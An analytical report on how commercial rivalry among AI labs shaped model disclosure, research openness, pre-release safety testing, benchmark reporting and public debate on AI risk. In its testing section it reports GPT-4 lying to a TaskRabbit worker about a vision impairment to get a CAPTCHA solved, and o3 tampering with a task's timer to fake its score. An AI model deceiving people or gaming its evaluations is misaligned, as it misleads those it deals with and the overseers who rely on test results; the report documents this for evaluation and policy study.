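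OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more about safety than about training. Neither earned a point for computation or for the properties of its training data, but each earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% of those for safeguards built into the model. They could have withheld training details for safety, but a lab protecting trade secrets would disclose much the same things, because test results reveal little about how to build a model. Google earned 20% for risks and 40% for safeguards, so it withheld more about matters that have less to do with protecting its methods.

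Competition does not always discourage disclosure. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the Index's history, and the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. Business customers build a model into their own products and bear some of the risk, so they have reason to ask what is in it. IBM advertises its models as a trustworthy alternative to those trained on pirated data. These customers reward openness much as customers in Tsoy's model reward reliability. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities explain much of the variation, since the market neither forces companies to be open nor prevents it.

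The Index also cannot be used to compare scores from before and after the chatbot race began, because its first edition appeared in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT.

### Fewer company papers, better documented

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding of about 49,800 papers at ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

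Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to analyze 56,800 papers published at five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They counted a paper as industrial if at least one author worked for a company. By this broader measure, too, industry's share of papers peaked before ChatGPT's release, between 2018 and 2021, and then fell.

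The race that began in late 2022 therefore cannot have started the decline. It may have prolonged the decline, but Gnewuch and Ruas have no data after 2022, and Coakley and colleagues do not try to measure ChatGPT's effect. A falling share also does not mean that companies published fewer papers. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so companies could have published more while universities grew faster. Gnewuch and Ruas add that companies may have moved research to preprint servers and their own websites, which a count of conference papers would miss.

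Coakley and colleagues also checked whether each paper documented seven things that another team would need to repeat the experiment, including the code, the data and the hardware. In most comparisons, academic papers did better from 2014 to 2017 and papers with industry authors did better from 2018 onwards. Over the whole period, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, as might be expected if the earlier and later differences offset each other.

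Companies became better at documenting their papers even as they grew more secretive about their models. Coakley and colleagues tentatively suggest that the industry papers that remain are essentially academic research, whose code no longer gives a company an edge. If a company stops publishing its most valuable work, its remaining papers will look more open on average, even if nobody has become more willing to share.

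Machine learning researchers in general now publish more openly than they used to. The share of experimental papers that provided code and used open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The increase began before conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and Coakley and colleagues found no evidence that the checklists sped it up. They recorded whether a paper offered a link to code, but not whether the code was complete or worked.

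There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that a few leading companies have become more secretive about their most valuable work. Paper counts are a poor way to detect this, because withholding one discovery as important as the transformer would lower the total by only one.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Critics of the GPT-4 report objected mainly that nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Vice that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. She also wanted to know how much energy the training had used and how many hours people had spent rating answers. Schmidt argued that users need to know what biases the training data contains before they can decide where not to use the model.

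Training data matters for interpreting benchmark results because a model that has seen a test's questions during training may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. A minority of the questions in the exams it gave GPT-4 had also been in the data, so OpenAI ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. These were sensible precautions, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI found all the overlap.

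Wan and colleagues found that 12 of 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Only four reported the results of risk tests when they released a model. Wan and colleagues see a commercial reason for companies to report capabilities more often than risks, since strong results attract customers, while a published risk can help someone sue.

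Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, rejected the safety argument for OpenAI's secrecy. He wrote that anyone with enough resources could do what OpenAI had done, so the company was only protecting its place in the market. But if well-funded rivals did not need the details, withholding them would not protect that place for long either. Secrecy can at most delay rivals, and the experience with GPT-3 suggests by how much. OpenAI had published GPT-3's training settings, but Meta did not release a comparable model, OPT-175B, to researchers until two years later. Computing power, skilled staff and working code evidently mattered more than the published settings.

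Delaying publication helps more when defenders can use the time to fix the problem. If a researcher finds a bug in ordinary software, the maker can usually fix it before the details are published. But a lab may not know how to remove a fault from a trained model, and no software patch can stop people from believing a convincing fake. In such cases, publication may help attackers more than defenders. Secrecy, however, also hides the problem from people who might find a remedy. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, thought it fair for OpenAI to stop competitors from copying its model, but asked how outside researchers could suggest solutions when GPT-4 went wrong.

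A company can decide separately whether to publish each detail about a model, though much of this dispute treats publication as a single choice. Training methods are the most useful details to both rivals and well-funded malicious groups, so the case for withholding them is strongest. Publishing how much the training data overlaps with the tests would help outsiders judge a model's scores and would be of almost no use to attackers. The prompts from a risk test fall in between, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train a model to pass the test.

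Companies already disclose some security details and withhold others when it suits them. Anthropic and Google both cite security for some of their omissions, yet both describe in general terms how they protect their models from theft. A company can share more sensitive details with selected outsiders in confidence. OpenAI promised in the GPT-4 report to share more with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This would let outsiders examine the model without informing every rival, but the public would still depend on OpenAI to choose the examiners and decide what they could see.

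## What the record of pre-release testing shows

When outsiders cannot see how a company built a model, they depend more on the tests it ran before release. Critics of those tests most often say that testers have too little time. OpenAI spent about six months preparing GPT-4 for release, while some testers of a model it released two years later had only days. How much the shorter time matters depends on what testers would have done with more.

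### What testing time buys

An evaluator can run public benchmarks and try prompts that have broken other models on the first day, but working out why a model failed a task takes longer. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator's own software may have given it the wrong tools or cut its answer short. To find out, evaluators have to read through the failures, fix the software, improve the instructions and run the task again, a process they call elicitation. It matters most for dangerous abilities, because a criminal with months to try may draw out something that a hurried evaluator missed. METR, a US research nonprofit that tests for such abilities, had about 10 days with early versions of OpenAI's o1 in 2024. At the end, many of the failures still looked fixable, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

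Finding rare faults takes many repeated runs. If a fault appears in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 50 attempts has about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 95%. The developer then needs time to fix the fault, and the evaluators need time to check the fix.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that went wrong. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations.

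Charnock and colleagues base their argument on how evaluators work and what evaluators have said about short deadlines. They do not report an experiment comparing a team that had a week with a model to one that had a month. They also assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so more weeks mean more hours of expert work. A company could make up for some of the lost time by paying for a larger team, although some steps have to be done in order.

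Evaluators can also use their time better with deeper access. Most can only send a model prompts and read its answers. With more access, they can see how likely the model was to choose each word, which gives a more precise measurement from fewer runs. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, which can bring out abilities that its safety training has hidden. An evaluator who has a month but cannot fine-tune the model may therefore miss something that an evaluator with fine-tuning access would find in a week.

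Besides delaying a release, longer tests take up the time of company staff, who have to supervise the evaluators, and deeper access increases the risk that trade secrets will leak. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the evaluators assess a different version from the one the company releases.

### What OpenAI did in GPT-4's six months

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, and released it in March 2023. More than 50 experts eventually probed the model for dangers in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and law. OpenAI also built automated tests for hate speech, advice on self-harm and help with crime that it could run on successive versions of the model.

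In the six months before it released GPT-4, OpenAI tested the model but also spent much of the time fixing it. On OpenAI's internal tests, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding invented facts in answers to open questions, and 29 points higher when the models had to stick to a supplied text.

The best-known outside test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without human help. It connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as tricking a particular person into revealing information. In one task, the model asked a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the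 worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final model before anyone could judge these abilities reliably, but it released GPT-4 anyway. OpenAI dates its own adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before the release, although it had tested several similar versions earlier.

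GPT-4's testing is a useful baseline for length but not an example of complete testing, because its outside evaluators worked on unfinished versions of the model. Critics later objected to the same practice in the testing of o3.

### Days to test o3

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some had less than a week. Five days after the report, OpenAI released the newest model, o3, which works through a problem at length before answering.

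The sources blamed competition, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says they described OpenAI as trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person familiar with the testing of o3, who said testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, but "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Another person told the newspaper that testers had found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 two months into testing. If that is right, a test lasting a few days could well have missed them.

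The *Financial Times*' sources also criticized what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to checking for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning models on specialized data, but it had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, included a result for a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o but none for fine-tuned versions of newer models. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, instead of the models it released.

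OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practice and described its methods openly.

In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported that METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. In that time, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at METR's tasks. On a task that asked it to make code run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer so that the code appeared to take almost no time. METR did not think the results showed a significant risk of catastrophe. But in a passage quoted in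 TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had evaluated the models "in a relatively short time" and with simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, gave outsiders little time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI gave METR an early version of GPT-4.5 only a week before its release.

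| Model | Released | Known testing period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 6 months of safety work in total |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 1 week, on an earlier version |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR: 15 days, on earlier versions; some other testers: less than a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators: 1 week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK institute: less than a week |

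The GPT-4 figure in the first row covers everything OpenAI did to make the model safer, while the later figures cover only the time that particular testers had access. OpenAI's account of ARC's work doesn't give a number of days, so ARC may not have had much longer with GPT-4 than METR had with o3. OpenAI also had a version of o3 by December 2024, when it let the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, test a preview. Its own staff could therefore study earlier versions of the model for at least four months before its release.

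The accounts of people who worked on both GPT-4 and later models are harder to dismiss, because these people are comparing their own deadlines. Their accounts are good evidence that some testers had much less time, and fairly good evidence that managers wanted to release sooner because of rivals. But the sources are anonymous, and no internal document has shown that managers cut a particular test to beat a competitor's launch.

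Windows Central reported similar complaints about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the safety team ran its tests. "They planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe," one person said. A company can still postpone a launch after planning the party, but a fixed date makes it harder for testers to ask for more time.

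### When a shorter test loses little

OpenAI spent some of GPT-4's six months of testing finding experts in each field, deciding which dangers to look for and writing automated tests. It did not have to repeat this work for the next model, because it could reuse the tests and call the same experts. A program can also score thousands of answers overnight, while people would need weeks to read them. A drop in testing time from months to weeks could therefore reflect experience as well as haste.

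Some releases need less testing because little has changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access may be enough to test a minor update or a model that poses little risk. They would reserve the deepest access for large jumps in ability and for cases where the release decision depends on the test results.

Reused tests work well for known dangers but are less useful for an ability that earlier models lacked, which is also where detection fails in the formal model by Bova and colleagues. Automation would not explain why newer OpenAI models lack fine-tuning results, since a faster method should make those tests easier to run. The tests a company dropped are therefore better evidence of weaker testing than the number of days it spent testing.

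The dispute over checkpoints also depends on how much a model changes before release. The o3 preview that OpenAI showed in December 2024 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, and 88% with almost unlimited computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different model, and it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. These scores do not disprove OpenAI's claim, which concerned later checkpoints than the preview, but they show how much two models with the same name can differ. Outsiders could not compare the versions that the safety testers saw with the one that customers received.

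Companies can also change a model after release. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders enough information to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in use from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. A company may also use more than one model at once. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), Anthropic reported in 2026 that it could redirect requests to another model, Opus 4.8, when they triggered the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model. This may well make the product safer, but a test of one model then does not cover all the responses a user may receive.

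Independent researchers could check for such changes by repeating the tests, but six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or prohibited competitive uses in ways that might discourage this. One person scored all nine companies and a co-author then audited the evidence, so individual scores may be somewhat subjective. The finding that no company offered a way to match a model to its safety report is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for exceptions.

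### Late and missing reports

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, almost three months after the model's release. Under the rules printed with it, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated the remaining risk as medium or lower. If OpenAI followed these rules, it had reached that rating by May, but customers already using the model could not read the reasons until August.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. It had also called Bard an experiment in 2023. Calling a model experimental lets users know to expect faults, but it does not reduce the harm a capable model could do, and anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro within days.

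OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. OpenAI did have more powerful models and was about to release o3, so this is a reasonable argument for a shorter system card, but it is a weaker one for publishing none, because GPT-4.1 was considerably better at programming than GPT-4o. OpenAI alone decided whether the model was important enough to need one.

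A late report does not prove that the tests were late, because a company may finish its tests, release the model and then take time to write and check a long document. However, outsiders who learn about the tests only after the release cannot influence it. Competition is a plausible reason for releasing a model before its report is ready, since waiting would lose the company sales and it loses little by publishing the report late. Neither Google nor OpenAI gave competition as its reason.

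### What developers report about social effects

A few cases cannot show whether testing has declined across the industry. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected the reports that developers issued with 186 models, along with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, harmful content, privacy, environmental costs and data labelers' working conditions. A report received 0 for a subject it did not cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for results with enough detail to understand them.

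| Year | Models | All seven subjects | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

*Average detail of developers' reports at release, from 0 to 3. Yearly averages calculated from the quarterly figures of Reuel and colleagues.*

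The average fell most between 2022 and 2023, as the chatbot race began, but it had already dropped to 0.61 in the last quarter of 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in the final weeks of that quarter. The mix of developers also changed, and the 2022 figures cover only 17 models. The declines in reporting at individual companies are more telling. Meta reported detailed bias results for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

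To find out why, they interviewed 10 people who worked for model developers. One person at a for-profit company said that evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". That fits a company under commercial pressure, but also one that watches its costs. The same person also said that the company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Another said that companies kept quiet about their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Others pointed out that nobody had good methods for measuring some effects.

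Developers covered harmful content more consistently than any other subject. Interviewees said that business customers worry that toxic output could damage their reputations, and that leading labs test for it intensively. Tsoy's market model predicts this pattern, in which companies spend more on faults that customers notice and would pay to avoid. Only about 8% of the developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, which customers cannot see in a chatbot's answers.

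The later evaluations by outsiders were much more detailed, averaging 2.64 against 0.77 for developers. This gap partly reflects how the team chose its sources. It searched for outside papers about particular subjects, and a paper about bias will describe its tests for bias in detail. A developer's report covers the whole model and scores 0 on every subject it leaves out.

These scores also measure what companies published, and a company may run a test without reporting it. Reuel and colleagues excluded tests for dangers such as biological weapons, an area where governments and specialist groups had become more active. A lab could have moved staff from bias testing to weapons testing without testing less overall. The study is therefore strong evidence that developers published less about social effects, but weaker evidence that they tested less.

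### How companies present their scores

Companies also compete on capability benchmarks, choosing which ones to report and publishing the scores themselves. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of benchmark progress, gives 89.8% as the estimated score for human experts, so Google could present Gemini Ultra as better than both its main rival and human experts.

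The two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 had seen five sample questions with answers and then answered each test question once. Gemini Ultra had worked through each question 32 times. If enough of its attempts agreed, the most common answer counted, and otherwise the model gave a single answer without showing any reasoning. Google's technical report included the results for both models under both methods:

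| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five sample questions, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned attempts | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 2.7 points on MMLU when both used the more elaborate method, and trailed by 2.7 when both used the simpler one. Both comparisons are valid, and a customer willing to pay for 32 attempts might care more about the elaborate method. But Google widened its lead to 3.6 points by comparing its own model's better score with GPT-4's lower one. Google disclosed the difference by labelling the methods, although few people who saw the headline would have known what the labels meant. Such small gaps mattered because the leading models were so close, with four strong models within four points of one another on MMLU by 2024.

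Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS started in 2023, ranks models by public vote. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Scores are harder for a company to present selectively when the public supplies them, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

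Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if the versions are equally good. If chance alone typically moves a score about 10 points up or down, the best of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above their true level on average. New votes after the release should gradually remove this advantage, but not the benefit of learning what voters like, which is another reason to test many versions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

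The site's operators disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could submit models for private testing. However, Meta used the system to place near the top of the ranking with a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret is a common remedy for tuning models to the test. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, using six invented AI companies, 13 benchmarks and customers who partly trusted the scores. When all the benchmarks became secret, the gap between a model's score and how well it served customers shrank on 10 of them but widened on the other three. For instance, scores on a medical benchmark's hidden questions depended more on general reasoning, at which the companies were already strong, and less on medical knowledge.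 The simulated scores rose although the models had not become more useful to doctors. Dave and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis to test on real leaderboards, since the result depends on how they designed the hidden questions.

### Testing at the pace of releases

Dave and colleagues also measured how often real labs improved their best scores on 20 benchmarks between 2023 and 2026. For each benchmark, they counted the months between the dates when a lab beat its own record.

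| Lab | Median months between advances | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Anthropic | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| xAI | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 5.2 |

*Rounded from the figures of Dave and colleagues.*

An outside evaluation lasting 20 business days would take up about a third of the typical interval at OpenAI or Anthropic, and about a fifth at Meta. Six months of safety work, as with GPT-4, would be longer than the typical interval at all three labs. Long tests are still possible, because a lab can train one model while others test the previous one. But every extra week shortens the time a new model holds the record, so the commercial cost of waiting is high.

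The figures do not show that competition sped up the labs. They begin in 2023, so they cannot be compared with an earlier period, and a lab could also beat its records more often because of better methods or more computing power. They also measure improvements in scores rather than releases. A lab may release several models that do not beat its best score, and each still needs some testing.

Evaluators have to keep up with all the labs at once. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. A week later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and xAI announced Grok 4.5. To spend 20 business days testing each model before its announcement, a group would have had to test all four at the same time in the second half of June.

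Tests also become less useful as models improve. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* tracks scores from October 2024 to July 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can fix real software problems. The odds that the best models would solve a problem rose almost sixfold each year. At that rate, if the best model solves half the problems, the best model a year later will solve about 85%, and 97% the year after. By July 2026 the leading models had reached 96–97%, and developers were moving to harder tests. On one of these, the best model scored no more than 64%. The trend is based on only 14 results, some of them reported by the companies themselves, but scores on other benchmarks have followed a similar pattern.

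Tests for dangerous abilities can lose their usefulness in the same way, as they do in the simulation by Bova and colleagues. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to build harder tests. They could build them between releases, but a group that moves from one launch to the next all year has little chance to do so.

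## Whether rivalry made positions on openness and risk more extreme

In early 2023, a public dispute broke out over what AI labs should publish. Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, and a few weeks later OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret. By the end of May, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a warning that AI might threaten humanity.

The claim that competition made positions more extreme could mean that opinions spread further apart. Surveys that asked the same question in different years would show this as a widening range of answers. It could also mean that fewer people held views in between, even if the extremes stayed where they were. Or it could mean that particular people and companies adopted more extreme views, which only a record of their views over time can show. More heated public argument is not evidence of any of these changes, because people who had long disagreed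 may have just begun to do so in public.

Rivalry could plausibly make positions more extreme. A lab that cannot build the best model can still stand out through its stance on openness, which Lambert saw as a way to succeed besides being first or best. Strong claims also attract more public attention. Staff can move to employers who share their views, so companies' positions may diverge even if nobody changes their mind. Only the first of these effects depends directly on commercial competition. Strong claims would attract attention on social media even in a field with no products to sell, and people also change jobs for reasons of conscience.

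### OpenAI's case for secrecy

OpenAI's position on openness changed greatly. At its founding in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish their code and would share any patents with the world, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Ilya Sutskever came to regard that policy as a mistake. Just after GPT-4's release, he told The Verge that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise, as Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*.

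He also ranked his reasons for the secrecy around GPT-4, which OpenAI's technical report had not done. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change once it became easy to do great harm with the models.

Sutskever's belief that openness would become dangerous may still have been sincere, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 before it had a language product to protect. He also granted that the critics' argument that wider study of models would help people develop safeguards had "merit", and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that reason.

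Some of the critics had commercial interests too. William Falcon of Lightning AI told VentureBeat that OpenAI had become closed because of "pressure to monetize" and because others kept copying its products. But he said many of the people complaining online were OpenAI's competitors, who mainly objected to being unable to replicate its results. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons to withhold details but worried about power concentrating in a few companies. She wanted independent bodies to help decide what was safe to release.

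### Meta's case for openness

Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers and officials, but within days somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, where anyone could download them.

In a *New York Times* article from May 2023, reprinted by the NZ Herald, Yann LeCun called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake". He argued that AI progresses faster when research is open, and that consumers and governments would reject AI controlled by a couple of powerful companies. He thought small groups could already produce disinformation, and that social networks could stop it from spreading. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google replied that the company wanted to think more carefully about releasing code that people might misuse.

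That worry was not confined to Meta's rivals, which had products to defend. Moussa Doumbouya, a researcher at Stanford, got a chatbot that his university had built on LLaMA to explain how to dispose of a body without being caught. He told colleagues in a private chat that distributing the technology would be like "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store".

Openness suited Meta's business. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) says that a leading model is the business goal for a company like OpenAI, whereas Meta can also use advanced AI as a tool for its social networks. Meta therefore had less to lose by giving a model away, and it stood to gain if outside developers built on its technology. LeCun predicted that "the platform that will win will be the open one". Mike Schroepfer, Meta's former chief technology officer, said competition was making other companies less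 open. Slashdot's *Meta Says There's Been No Downside To Sharing AI Technology* quotes him as saying "everyone is closing down as it becomes competitively important".

LeCun's views, however, predated the chatbot race. He founded Meta's AI research division in 2013, and Falcon, who once worked in his lab, remembered everything there being open source. His position was also less absolute than the public dispute suggested. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he told a US Senate committee in September that not every model could or should be open, and that proprietary models had a role.

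About six weeks later, LeCun was much sharper. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he had accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting governments to write rules that protect established companies. He may have grown angrier in those six weeks, but people also tend to speak more sharply in an online argument than at a Senate hearing. Anyone who followed only the argument would have thought him more extreme than his testimony shows.

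### The two open letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, published the March letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter described labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". In *Why They're Worried*, MIT researchers Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. The pair sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

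Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". They signed mainly to get developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, thought nothing else would have attracted so much coverage. Others hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious without falling behind.

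These interviews are good evidence that the desire to draw attention to an issue can make a debate look more extreme than the people in it, because moderates signed a text stronger than their own views. They are weaker evidence about commercial rivalry, because many of the signatories were academics and they were protesting against the race. Struckman and Kupiec wrote their paper for a university course, and the roughly one in four people who answered may not be typical even of the early signatories.

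The Center for AI Safety in California published a one-sentence statement in May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as TIME reported, and so did Sutskever. No Meta employees were listed as signatories. The organizers said they wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks.

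LeCun's charge of regulatory capture could explain why competitors signed together and why Meta stayed away, since strict rules might hurt open models most. Altman's conduct gives the charge some support, because he called for global regulation while resisting the European Union's proposals. But it does not explain why Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, signed, or Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award for the same line of research. Meta's interests might explain why LeCun disagreed with the other two, but they hardly explain why Bengio and Hinton were alarmed.

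The motives of the lab heads are harder to judge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10–25% while continuing to build the technology. They may have believed those figures and felt unable to stop alone, or giving the warnings may have done them little harm. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traces disputes about AI risk to differences in standards of evidence, priorities among dangers, and views of when precaution is premature. These differences can arise without rivalry between companies.

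### What researchers believed

In his attack on the lab leaders, LeCun also wrote that "very few" of his academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios, according to a copy of the post in the online thread *Regulate Us!*. That claim can be checked against *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which that autumn surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading venues. About 14 months earlier, before ChatGPT was released, the research group AI Impacts had asked some of the same questions, so comparing the results also shows whether opinions moved apart.

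| Cause of human extinction or similar disempowerment | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 19 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 29 |

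*Probabilities that researchers gave, from Grace and colleagues. The last two columns are in percentage points.*

Researchers already disagreed widely about extinction risk before the chatbot race, and they did not move noticeably further apart in its first year. The standard deviation (how far answers typically lie from the mean) and the interquartile range (the width of the band that holds the middle half of answers) were both large in 2022, and neither changed much by late 2023.

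Answers to a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI became slightly less extreme. The average probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. LeCun was right that most researchers thought catastrophe unlikely, but those who took the risk seriously were not rare.

Many respondents held views between the extremes. In 2023, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. When Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, about 80% chose the current pace or one somewhat slower or faster, while 5% chose much slower and 16% much faster. Some people in the public argument had far stronger views, from LeCun, who put the risk at 0%, to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put it at almost 100%.

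The comparison has weaknesses. The 2022 groups were so small that a modest change in spread could have gone undetected. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences, while the 2023 survey drew on six venues, and only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. The results also describe the field as a whole rather than tracking the same individuals over time, and they provide little evidence about the few executives and scientists who led the public dispute.

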